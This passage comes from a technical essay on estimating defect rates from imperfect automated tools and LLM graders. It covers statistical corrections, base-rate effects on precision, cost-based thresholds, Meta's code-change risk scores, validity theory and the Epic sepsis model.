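When defects are rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from specificity. At a defect rate of 1%, the formula multiplies the specificity term by 0.98 and the sensitivity term by 0.0001. The team should therefore spend most of its labels on sound changes, drawn at random from flagged and unflagged ones alike. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few items of each kind first, then dividing the rest by this rule:

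sound labels / defective labels = (1/F − 1) × √[(1 − spec) / (1 − sens)]

In the running example, that means about eight sound changes for every defective one. With 1,000 labels, the margin of error is then roughly ±2.0 percentage points, compared with ±2.6 for an equal split. The rule uses the flag rate in place of the true defect rate, which works well only if the two are similar. Here they are 5.75% and 1%. Minimising the variance directly gives a ratio of 54 to 1 but only reduces the margin to ±1.9 points, so the rule loses little precision. The larger problem is that a two-point margin is too wide to measure a rate of 1%.

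Lee and colleagues tested the interval on a simulated grader that flagged 70% of defective items (sensitivity) and passed 90% of sound ones (specificity). They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 defect rates from 0 to 100%, each with 1,000 test items and 200 labels. Their interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw flag rate almost never did, except at a few defect rates.

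They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models. Here a "defect" is an answer that loses the vote. GPT-4.1-mini graded six models, and human votes on 10% of the comparisons were used to estimate its error rates. The correction reduced the bias for all six models. The intervals contained the true rate in 95 to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

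A team with 1,000 labels could instead ignore the grader and count defects in a random sample. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats this, assuming unlimited unlabelled items and a grader whose sensitivity and specificity are equal. Both need to be above about 85% if half of all items are defective and, by the same formula, above 99% if 1% are. They acknowledge that the graders they examined aren't always accurate enough.

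### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a newer method, estimates the defect rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The team labels a random sample from the batch and subtracts the sample's true defect rate from the tool's flag rate in that sample. It then subtracts this difference from the flag rate of the whole batch. For example, if the tool flags 5.75% of the labelled changes and 1% are defective, the difference is 4.75 percentage points. If the tool also flags 5.75% of the whole batch, the estimated defect rate is 5.75% − 4.75% = 1%.

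A refinement called PPI++ starts from the defect rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it according to the tool's flags:

estimate = defect rate in sample + λ × (flag rate in batch − flag rate in sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the tool. PPI++ picks the λ that minimizes the variance. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI always has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and that for yes-or-no labels PPI++ does as well as any method can without further assumptions.

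The table shows the results of their variance formulas for the running example, with 1,000 randomly chosen changes labelled and a very large number unlabelled. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance.

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Counting defects in the labelled sample | 0.31 |
| PPI++ | 0.30 |
| PPI | 0.70 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.93 |

Two of the three corrections give worse estimates than ignoring the tool, and the best one is only slightly better. The tool raises so many false alarms that its flags contain little information about a 1% defect rate. The team does better by using the flags to decide what to label. Labelling all 575 flagged changes and 500 others, as in the earlier plan, takes 1,075 labels and gives a standard error of about 0.19 points.

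Automated scores help more when failures are common. If half of all items are defective and the grader is 95% accurate on both defective and sound items, PPI++ needs about a fifth as many labels as simple counting.

The one advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that its labels don't have to come from a random sample. Suppose the team's labelled set comes from old incident records and half of it is defective. The tool flags 42.5% of that set, which is 7.5 points too low. PPI would add those 7.5 points to the new batch's flag rate and give a defect rate of 13.25%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 1%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the labelled set and the test set had different defect rates. But Rogan–Gladen needs the tool to have the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets. If the bugs in old incidents are easier to spot, its estimate will be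 wrong too.

Some teams only need to know whether the defect rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn a limit on the defect rate into a limit on the flag rate, then lower the second limit to allow for uncertainty about the grader. This keeps the chance of passing a model whose defect rate is too high at or below a chosen level, such as 5%.

In the running example, a limit of 2% defects corresponds to a flag rate of 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 6.5%. If the error rates come from 100 defective and 500 sound changes, the allowance for uncertainty lowers the highest passing flag rate to about 4.9%. The batch has a flag rate of 5.75% and fails, although its true defect rate is half the limit. Even a batch with no defects would probably fail, because false alarms alone give it a flag rate of about 5%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their test is less likely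 than PPI to pass a sound model. They accept this because their method shows how the grader goes wrong, which helps a team choose a better grader.

### Comparing two AI models

A grader can wrongly flag one model's good answers more often than another's. Suppose two AI models each produce defective answers 1% of the time, and a grader catches 80% of the defects from both. The grader's specificity is 95% on model A but 93% on model B, perhaps because B writes in a blunter style that the grader flags as rude. Model A's flag rate is then 5.75%, as in the running example, while B's is 0.80 × 1% + 0.07 × 99% = 7.73%.

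B looks about a third worse than A, although the two are equally good. Correcting both with the error rates measured on A gives B an estimated defect rate of (0.0773 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 3.6%, and widens the gap between them from 2 percentage points to 2.6.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, and two other models graded their answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one grader's raw grades put it 13 points behind and the other's put it 12 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models widened these gaps to 33 and 22 points, with intervals that ruled out a tie.

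Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the intervals ran from about −64 to +53 points for one grader and from −64 to +35 for the other. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead was about three times the true margin.

Fiedler recommends calculating sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model and comparing the two values. In biology, the gap between them was a clear warning. The two graders scored 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, barely better than guessing, and 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's.

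However, a small gap doesn't prove that sharing error rates is safe. On mathematics questions the two AI models were almost tied, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead, and the gap could plausibly have been zero for both graders. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind with one grader and 6 with the other, and both intervals again excluded a tie. If the result matters, the team should label some answers from every model it compares, although this loses much of the saving from a shared correction.

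### Graders that accept almost everything

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the National University of Singapore, tested 14 language models as graders. Each model wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged all the models' feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, meaning it was wrong or referred to code that didn't exist.

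With invalid feedback as the defect, most graders had a specificity above 96% but a sensitivity below 25%, so they accepted nearly all feedback, valid or not. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest sensitivity, 53.5%, but the lowest specificity, 83.8%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer graders may do better. The pattern is easy to overlook in any grader, because one with 25% sensitivity and 96% specificity would still judge about 91% of this feedback correctly.

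Such a grader also makes good and bad models look more alike than they are. The share of invalid feedback ranged from under 5% for Claude 3 Opus to 13.5% for GPT-4. If the true rate rises from 7.5% to 13.5%, this grader's flag rate rises only from 5.6% to 6.8%.

A majority vote of all 14 graders misjudged a model's share of valid feedback by up to 14.8 percentage points, only slightly better than the worst single grader's 17.6. Part of the error came from the 9.7% of verdicts that were missing or unusable, and repairing many of them cut the vote's largest error to 4.8 points. But the graders also made the same mistakes. If 14 graders each caught one defect in five and their errors were unrelated, about 4% of defects would get past all of them. In the study, more than a quarter did. A second language model is therefore a doubtful choice for the independent detector described earlier.

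Rejecting feedback when at least four graders objected worked better, with a largest error of 2.8 points. But this rule caught only 31% of the invalid feedback, and the researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

Their most accurate method extends the Rogan–Gladen equation to all the graders and models at once. The share of model i's feedback that grader j accepts should be

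valid share of i × specificity of j + invalid share of i × (1 − sensitivity of j)

This gives 196 observed shares, one for each pair, and 42 unknowns: a valid share for each of the 14 models, and a sensitivity and specificity for each of the 14 graders. A computer searches for the values that best fit the observed shares. Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because the search tended to produce estimates that were too lenient in the same way as the graders. With labels for one model's feedback, the method performed as well as the four-objection rule. With labels for five models, the error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points across the six choices of which model to leave out.

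According to the team's project page, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, this needs just a handful of labelled datasets. Each dataset covers all of one model's feedback, around 1,000 items, and labelling five took about 200 hours of expert work. That effort is worthwhile only if the team can reuse the results for many later models, which requires each grader to be equally strict with all of them. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption. It held well enough for six models on one task, but failed badly on Fiedler's biology questions.

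## What a flag means when defects are rare, and where to set the threshold

A team that has estimated a tool's sensitivity and specificity can work out how likely a flagged item is to be defective. This probability, called the tool's precision, depends heavily on how common defects are.

### One tool at three base rates

Call the base rate b. The tool correctly flags a share sens × b of all items and wrongly flags a share (1 − spec) × (1 − b). Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives Bayes' theorem for a flag:

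precision = sens × b / [sens × b + (1 − spec) × (1 − b)]

The tool in the running example has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The table keeps those fixed and varies only the number of defective changes among the 10,000.

| Base rate | Defects caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 13.9% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

The number of false alarms stays almost the same, because most changes are sound in all three rows. The number of defects caught falls by a factor of ten from one row to the next.

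The same formula is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is defective by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 for this tool. At a base rate of 1%, the odds are 1 to 99 before the flag and 16 to 99 after it. For half the flags to be right, the multiplier would have to be 99. A tool with 80% sensitivity would then need a specificity of 99.2%. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would need a specificity of 99.92%.

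This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same as the base rate changes, and they may not. If a team improves its testing, the obvious bugs disappear first. The remaining bugs are rarer and probably harder to catch, so precision falls further than the table shows.

### Spies and loyal employees

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s with tests meant to diagnose patients or predict what they would do. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. They complained that published work on such tests almost never gave base rates, so readers usually couldn't tell whether a test was efficient. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen also noticed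 colleagues treating a sign's sensitivity as if it were its precision.

The code-review tool fails their strict standard, because a team that flagged nothing would be right more often than one that followed the tool's flags. But counting correct decisions treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. A team that would rather read six harmless changes than suffer one outage may still want the tool.

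The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied the same arithmetic to polygraph tests, which the Department of Energy was using to screen its staff. The council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed the test had an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, which it thought was better than real polygraphs achieve. It then calculated the results at two thresholds.

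| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

With the stricter threshold for failing, the test classifies 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. The council concluded that polygraphs weren't accurate enough to rely on for screening staff. If agencies used them at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation, never directly to action against the employee. Doctors sometimes screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, but the council pointed out that those tests are either far more accurate than the polygraph or backed by a better follow-up test for people who screen positive, which polygraph screening lacked.

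The department later limited most testing to specific causes. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* cites the department as saying that this cut the number of employees subject to polygraphs from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500. A rule like this can also raise precision if the people it selects are more likely than average to be a threat.

### Test sets that are half defective

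The National Research Council also imagined giving the polygraph to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. At the threshold that catches 80% of liars, 83% of the suspects who fail are guilty. Among the employees who failed the same test at the same threshold, the figure was 0.5%.

Developers of automated tools often test them on sets that are half defective, because a random sample would contain too few defects to measure sensitivity well. On 500 defective and 500 sound changes, the tool in the running example would flag 400 of the defective ones and 25 of the sound ones, for a precision of 94%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, but if 1% of a customer's changes were defective, 86% of the flags would be wrong.

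In real use there are 99 sound changes for every defective one, so each false alarm in the balanced set should count 99 times, which gives a precision of 400 / (400 + 25 × 99) = 13.9%. This weighting also magnifies the sampling error. With 25 false alarms among 500 sound changes, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 93% to 97%, which puts precision in use between roughly 10% and 20%. Reweighting doesn't help if the team filled the sound half of the set with unusually clean changes.

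### Ranking, calibration and a fixed budget

People often call a score "accurate" without saying whether it ranks items well, is calibrated (its scores can be read as probabilities), or catches many defects within the number of items reviewers have time to read. A score can do one of these well and another badly.

Dividing calibrated scores by ten keeps their ranking but makes them ten times too low. Giving every change a score of 1% would be calibrated, because 1% of the changes are defective, but it wouldn't help reviewers decide where to look.

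A tool that ranks changes better overall can still catch fewer defects within a fixed review budget. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 defects, and reviewers can read only 5% of the changes. Tool A puts 60 of the defects in its top 5%, with the other 40 spread randomly through the remaining 95%. Tool B puts only 30 in its top 5%, with the other 70 spread evenly through the rest of its top half. Tool B has the larger area under the ROC curve, 0.80 against 0.78, but it catches half as many defects.

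To check calibration, a team groups items by score and compares the average score in each group with the share that turn out defective. This takes many labels when defects are rare. Among 1,000 changes with scores near 2%, the team should expect about 20 defects, but chance alone could easily produce anywhere from 11 to 29.

Meta's scores overstate the probability of a fault because Abreu and colleagues trained the models on data with extra faults. A team can correct for this by dividing each score's odds by about 100, since the odds of a fault were 1 to 5 in training and 1 to 499 in reality. A score of 0.5 then becomes a probability of about 1%, and a score of 0.9 becomes about 8%. The correction works only if the scores were calibrated for the training data's fault rate.

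### Setting the threshold by cost

A calibrated score lets a team choose its threshold from the costs of the two errors. Suppose a change has probability p of being defective. Flagging it risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. Passing it risks a miss, at an expected cost of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

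p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. That is the assumption behind judging a tool by its accuracy.

Suppose reviewing a flagged change takes one hour, and a defect that reaches users creates 50 hours of work. A false alarm wastes one hour. A miss takes up 49 more hours than a catch, which still requires an hour of review. The threshold is therefore 1 / (1 + 49) = 2%, assuming reviewers find every defect in the changes they read. If they find only half, reviewing a defective change prevents 25 hours of work on average instead of 50, and the threshold doubles to 4%.

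The rule applies to each change's own probability of being defective, so some flags may not be worth reading even when the average probability is high. In the running example, 13.9% of flagged changes are defective, far above 2%. But suppose the 275 lowest-scoring flags contain only 3 of the 80 defects. Reading them would take 275 hours and save 150, so the team should raise its threshold and read only the other 300.

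Vickers and Elkin turned this reasoning into a measure for comparing tools, called net benefit, in *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006). For n items and a threshold probability t,

net benefit = defects caught / n − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor equals C_FP / C_FN, so it converts false alarms into an equivalent number of missed defects. At t = 2%, 49 false alarms offset one caught defect. Per 10,000 changes, the running example's tool scores 80 − 495/49, or about 70, which makes it as good as a tool that catches 70 defects and raises no false alarms. Flagging nothing scores 0, and flagging everything scores 100 − 9,900/49, or about −102. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same tool scores 8 − 500/49, or about −2, so the team would be slightly better off without it.

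The losses from missed defects and needless reviews are usually guesses, so Vickers and Elkin recommended plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds. For a tool whose flags are fixed, the useful range runs from the defect rate among the changes it passes (20 / 9,425, or 0.21%) to the defect rate among those it flags (13.9%). If each review takes an hour, the tool is worth using when a defect would lose the team between about 7 and 470 hours. Reviewing no changes is better below that range, and reviewing every change is better above it. A team can therefore decide to use the tool even if its members' estimates of the time lost to an outage range from 40 to 200 hours.

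### Meta's diff risk score

Meta calls a code change a "diff", and its diff risk score predicts whether a diff will cause a severe incident, or SEV. Meta declares a SEV when, for example, a product's core function fails with no workaround, or a serious problem affects privacy, security or billing. Experts investigate each SEV and record what triggered it, so the labels are better than those in most research on predicting bugs, where researchers guess the faulty change from the later fix.

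Abreu and colleagues compared three language models with Meta's logistic regression. StarBERT is a general-purpose model trained on Meta's internal documents and code. The other two build on Code Llama, Meta's public coding model. iCodeLlama has 34 billion parameters and extra training on Meta's code, while iDiffLlama has 13 billion and was also trained on past diffs. The researchers tried both Llama models in two ways, first feeding the model's internal representation of a diff to a small separate classifier, then fine-tuning the model itself on diffs labelled by whether they had caused a SEV. They trained on changes from January 2022 to May 2023 and tested on changes from July to early October 2023. The table gives the share of SEVs captured when each model holds back, or "gates", the riskiest 5, 10 or 50% of changes.

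| Model | 5% gated | 10% gated | 50% gated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| StarBERT | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iCodeLlama, separate classifier | 10.8% | 18.0% | 69.2% |
| iCodeLlama, fine-tuned | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama, separate classifier | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iDiffLlama, fine-tuned | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

Fine-tuned iDiffLlama captures the most SEVs at every gate level. It also beat the local regression model in a second part of the company, whose changes it had not trained on. At the 10% gate there, it captured 39.4% of 160 SEVs, compared with 26.3% for the regression. The choice between fine-tuned iCodeLlama and the regression depends on the share of changes gated. iCodeLlama captures more SEVs at 5% and 10%, and slightly fewer at 50%, where the gap is only about five SEVs.

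Precision is very low at every gate because only 305 of roughly 181,000 test changes had caused a SEV. At the 10% gate, the best model holds back about 18,100 changes and captures 129 SEVs, a precision of 0.7%. Precision is 0.9% at the 5% gate and 0.3% at the 50% gate.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse a SEV is than delaying a harmless change, and choosing a gating budget implies a judgement about this. Moving from a 10% gate to a 50% gate holds back about 72,400 more changes and catches 141 more SEVs, or one for every 514 changes. By the cost rule, the larger gate is justified only if a SEV is over 500 times as bad as delaying a harmless change. That is plausible around Black Friday, when Meta uses the 50% gate, but much less plausible on an ordinary day.

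Engineers and managers at Meta chose thresholds by comparing the share of changes a gate would hold back with the share of SEVs it would capture, rather than by assigning a cost to each error (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025, *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*). To hold back 20% of changes, for example, they ran the model on three to six months of past changes and used the score that 20% of them exceeded as the cut-off.

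The percentages of SEVs "captured" in the table are shares of the SEVs that Meta traced to code changes, not of all SEVs. Abreu and colleagues' random baseline assumes that code changes cause all SEVs, but Mockus and colleagues also list hardware faults, network problems and surges in traffic as causes. Meta wrote in August 2025 that code changes cause more SEVs than any other category, and that configuration changes are another large category. If SEVs traced to code changes made up 45% of the total, for instance, the best model's 42.3% would be 19% of all SEVs.

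Gating a faulty change does not always prevent the fault, either. During a three-day freeze in July 2023, the tool gated 26% of changes, and their authors released about a third of those anyway by giving an approved reason. The rest waited, but a faulty change held until Monday can still cause an outage then. Mockus and colleagues explain that weekend freezes are mostly meant to delay incidents until more engineers are at work.

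The score beats the method it replaced, in which experts listed risky parts of the code base. The experts' lists would have gated 27.3% of past changes and captured about 38% of SEVs, while a regression model gating the same number would have captured 60.8%. In the winter freeze of 2023, Meta gated only 16% of changes. Engineers released 42% more changes than in the previous winter, with 52% fewer SEVs. These results are encouraging, but comparing two winters can't separate the score's effect from everything else that changed in a year.

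During one event in 2024, engineers released over 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have stopped. By August 2025 Meta was also building similar models for configuration changes.

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, July 2026) reports a randomised trial on 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. Half of them got an extra reviewer and a warning that the author could override. Authors in this group abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.6% more changes ended up with a score below the high-risk threshold, while the time from publishing a change to releasing it rose by only 0.45%. The trial is good evidence that the warning changes what people do. It is weaker evidence that the warning reduces defects, because the measures of success included a lower score but not incidents. Incidents would have been hard to use because, at the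 precision in the 2023 test, each half would contain about 70, and even a 20% reduction could easily be due to chance.

The largest shift is that low scores now let changes skip human review, as Adams and colleagues describe. The relevant measure for this use is the defect rate among the changes the tool passes. In the 2023 test, the half of changes that the best model rated safest contained about 35 of the 305 SEVs, or about one per 2,600 changes, compared with one per 594 overall. Those changes had normally gone through human review, so the rate without it might be higher. Meta's pipeline adds other checks, and Adams and colleagues found no sign of harm when they relaxed a threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. But they report incident rates only for all the changes the pipeline reviewed, without separating the periods before and after, so their figures can't show the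 effect of relaxing the threshold.

### When a miss would be catastrophic

If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the cost rule sets the threshold at about one in a million, and the team should flag nearly everything. The case for this is serious, because an hour of wasted review is a small loss and some harms can't be undone. Meta already accepts over a hundred false alarms per SEV, even though it recovers from SEVs.

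The rule's weak point is that it gives every false alarm the same weight, however many there are. Suppose the team has 575 hours for review. The present threshold flags 575 changes, so each gets an hour, and reviewers find 72 of the 80 defects among them (90%). A lower threshold flags 5,000 changes containing 95 defects, and each change gets about seven minutes. Reviewers would have to find about 76% of those defects to reach 72 again. People also tend to pay less attention to alerts that are usually wrong.

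Blocking changes has its own risks, since some of them may be security fixes. The National Research Council made a similar point about polygraphs. Security agencies could lose loyal staff they needed because of false alarms, and trust in the test could lead agencies to relax other precautions, which would help spies who passed.

A low threshold is easiest to defend when responding to a flag takes little effort and a better check follows. Of the 575 flagged changes, 13.9% are defective, so a second test starts from a much higher base rate than the first did. If it has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it flags 72 of the 80 defects and about 25 of the 495 sound changes, and precision rises to 74%. A team could wait for that second flag before blocking a release or accusing anyone. But the calculation assumes that the second test's errors are unrelated to the first's. If both tests react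 to the same harmless feature, such as a file's history of bugs, the second will repeat most of the 495 false alarms.

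## Telling validity from correlation

A tool that reacts only to a harmless feature can still beat the base rate, even though the defects themselves don't affect its scores.

### A tool that responds only to size

Take another 10,000 changes with 100 defects, and suppose that half the changes are large and half are small. Of the large ones, 1.8% are defective, compared with 0.2% of the small ones. A tool flags 20% of the large changes and 2% of the small ones, and within each group it picks at random. On average it gets these results:

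| | Changes | Defects | Flagged | Defects flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Large | 5,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |
| Small | 5,000 | 10 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 18.2 | 1.65% |

This tool's only information about a change is whether it is large, yet the 1,100 changes it flags include 18 defects, while 1,100 chosen at random would include 11. Its precision is 65% above the base rate, and more data would only make that result look more certain.

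Comparing the tool with a simple baseline reveals the problem. If the team picks 1,100 of the large changes at random, it catches about 20 defects (1,100 × 1.8%), slightly more than the tool does. The comparison is fair only if both methods flag the same number of changes. The baseline should also be the best simple rule anyone can think of, because random selection is easy to beat.

The team can also compare flagged and unflagged changes of the same size. Among large changes, 1.8% are defective whether flagged or not. A flag multiplies the odds of a defect by 0.20 / 0.20 = 1 among large changes and by 0.02 / 0.02 = 1 among small ones, so it doesn't help predict defects in either group. Across all changes, the multiplier is 0.182 / 0.109 = 1.67. Size produces this whole effect because it is a confounder, a variable that raises both the chance of a defect and the chance of a flag.

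This second test needs more defects than the first. The large changes contain 90 defects, and a tool that picks at random could easily flag 11 to 25 of them, for a precision of 1.1% to 2.5%. A tool that finds bugs only modestly better than chance would get similar results.

Broad size groups can make a tool look valid when it only measures size. If its score rises with the exact number of lines, it will flag the largest changes most often even within the "large" group, and those changes will also have the most defects. Narrower size bands help, as does a regression that includes both size and the score. It is also a mistake to group changes by something the defect itself affects. Reviewers write more comments on buggy changes, so comparing only changes with the same number of comments would hide some of a good tool's ability to detect defects.

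### What the accounts of validity demand

Psychologists met this problem early because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a solution in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). When no single outcome defines an attribute, researchers write down how it should relate to other things and check whether the scores follow. Cronbach and Meehl called these expected relations a nomological network. For code, researchers might predict that scores rise with the complexity of a change, fall once its author fixes a bug, and are unrelated to the day of the week. If a prediction fails, either the score or the theory behind the network may be wrong. If the network is loose, almost any score can pass, and even the size tool does quite well on the prediction about complexity.

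Campbell and Fiske set a harder test in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). Two methods of measuring the same attribute should agree, and measures of different attributes should agree less, even when they share a method. Suppose a grader and a panel of people both rate conversations for manipulation and for rudeness. The grader's manipulation ratings correlate at 0.45 with the panel's manipulation ratings but at 0.80 with the grader's own rudeness ratings, while the panel's two sets of ratings correlate with each other at only 0.20. The grader is probably rating general unpleasantness both times. A check against human labels of one behaviour, like the one Gupta and colleagues made for Bloom, can't reveal this.

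*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines validity by causation rather than correlation. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The size tool is not valid by this definition, because removing the bug from a large change without altering its length leaves the chance of a flag at 20%. A team can apply the definition directly with paired tests, in which it scores the same item with and without a defect.

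The causal account of validity fits detection better than forecasting. A bug is already in the code when the tool reads it, but an outage next month can't cause today's score. At most, the score can measure some present condition that leads to the outage.

Samuel Messick, in *Validity* (1989), and Michael Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), applied the term "validity" to the conclusions people draw from a score and how they use it. Messick required evidence and theory to support both, and he counted the consequences of using a test as part of the evidence. He also warned that a score can leave out part of the attribute it is meant to measure or be affected by something else.

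Kane asks for an argument that covers every step from score to decision. For a grader that helps decide whether to release an AI model, this means showing that the grader applied its instructions correctly, that the graded transcripts represent the wider set of possible test conversations, that test conversations resemble real ones, and that holding back a model with this score does more good than harm. Even excellent evidence that the grader followed its instructions can't make up for missing evidence that test conversations resemble real ones.

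These accounts differ on the size tool. Under Kane's, a team could use size to order a review queue, provided it claimed nothing more. Borsboom and colleagues would say that the tool doesn't measure defects, however well it orders the queue. A tool that responds only to real bugs but delivers its scores a week after release is valid on the causal account but useless to the team. Part of the disagreement is about what "validity" should mean, but a team still needs to know both whether its score responds to defects and whether the score is useful for the team's purpose.

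Kane's approach is the easiest to start with because it begins from a decision someone has to make. The risk is that a team can keep narrowing its claim until the evidence it already has is enough to support it. Causal evidence matters more when a team wants to rely on a score in conditions it hasn't tested.

### When a correlate is good enough

A correlate is good enough for ordering a review queue as long as it keeps predicting the outcome. A team with time to read 1,100 changes should choose large ones over a random selection, and it doesn't need to know why large changes have more bugs.

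But suppose the team starts using AI to write long, routine changes, while engineers make the small, delicate ones by hand. The defect rates swap, to 0.2% for large changes and 1.8% for small ones, and the overall base rate stays at 1%. The size tool now catches about 4 of the 100 defects, while a lottery would catch 11. A score that responded to the bugs themselves wouldn't reverse like this, though it might get worse if the new bugs were unfamiliar.

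People can also change a correlate on purpose. If engineers learn that large changes get flagged, they can split them into smaller ones that contain the same bugs.

A correlate is also a poor basis for judging a single item. Telling reviewers that a change is large doesn't help them know what to look for. A small change isn't necessarily safe because it wasn't flagged, since the tool passes 98% of the small changes that contain bugs.

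### Scores that should not move

A team can look for unwanted influences on a score by making an edit that shouldn't affect it, such as reformatting the code, renaming a variable or adding comments, and then scoring the item again. If the size tool counts blank lines, padding a small change with them until it counts as large raises its chance of being flagged from 2% to 20%.

The same test works on graders of conversations. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that, according to Anthropic, an AI judge may rate a reply as safe because it includes a warning, even though it also contains harmful information. To check for this, a team can add a standard warning to replies that experts have labelled harmful and see whether the grader's ratings improve. They shouldn't, because the harmful information is still there.

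When the team can't edit the items, it can check whether the score also predicts an outcome that should be unrelated to the risk. A bug score that predicts merge conflicts as well as it predicts outages may mainly reflect the size of the code change.

The team also needs to test separately whether a score predicts defects before anyone suspects them. Suppose an engineer suspects a bug and asks a senior colleague to look at the change. A score that counts reviewers will then go up. In old records it will seem to predict defects well, even though it rose only after the engineer suspected the bug. To test for this, the team finds when somebody first acted on a suspicion and discards every score from after that moment.

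### The Epic sepsis model

US hospitals learned why the timing of a risk score matters from a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis. Epic Systems, a patient-records software company, built the model from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression that scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8.

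In June 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on about 38,000 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation summarizes the results in *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, while Epic had claimed at least 0.76 in its information sheet. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Of the cases it caught, staff had failed to treat only 183 in time.

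According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a patient with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis, so doctors would have to examine eight such patients to find one case. (Healthcare Innovation puts this at 15 patients, but the counts support eight: 843 cases caught among roughly 6,900 stays with an alert.)

Part of the gap between 0.63 and 0.76 comes from the reference labels. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had therefore trained the model to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and doctors miss some cases. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the Michigan team instead used diagnostic criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention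 and from Medicare.

Epic disputed the conclusions. It said its system had helped save thousands of lives, and it cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina in which use of the model was associated with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. It also argued that Michigan's low threshold was bound to produce more false alarms. A low threshold does have that effect, but the area under the curve doesn't depend on the threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed more than 67% of cases. Later tests elsewhere agreed with Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering about 920,000 patients or stays and found an area of 0.65, whereas Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83.

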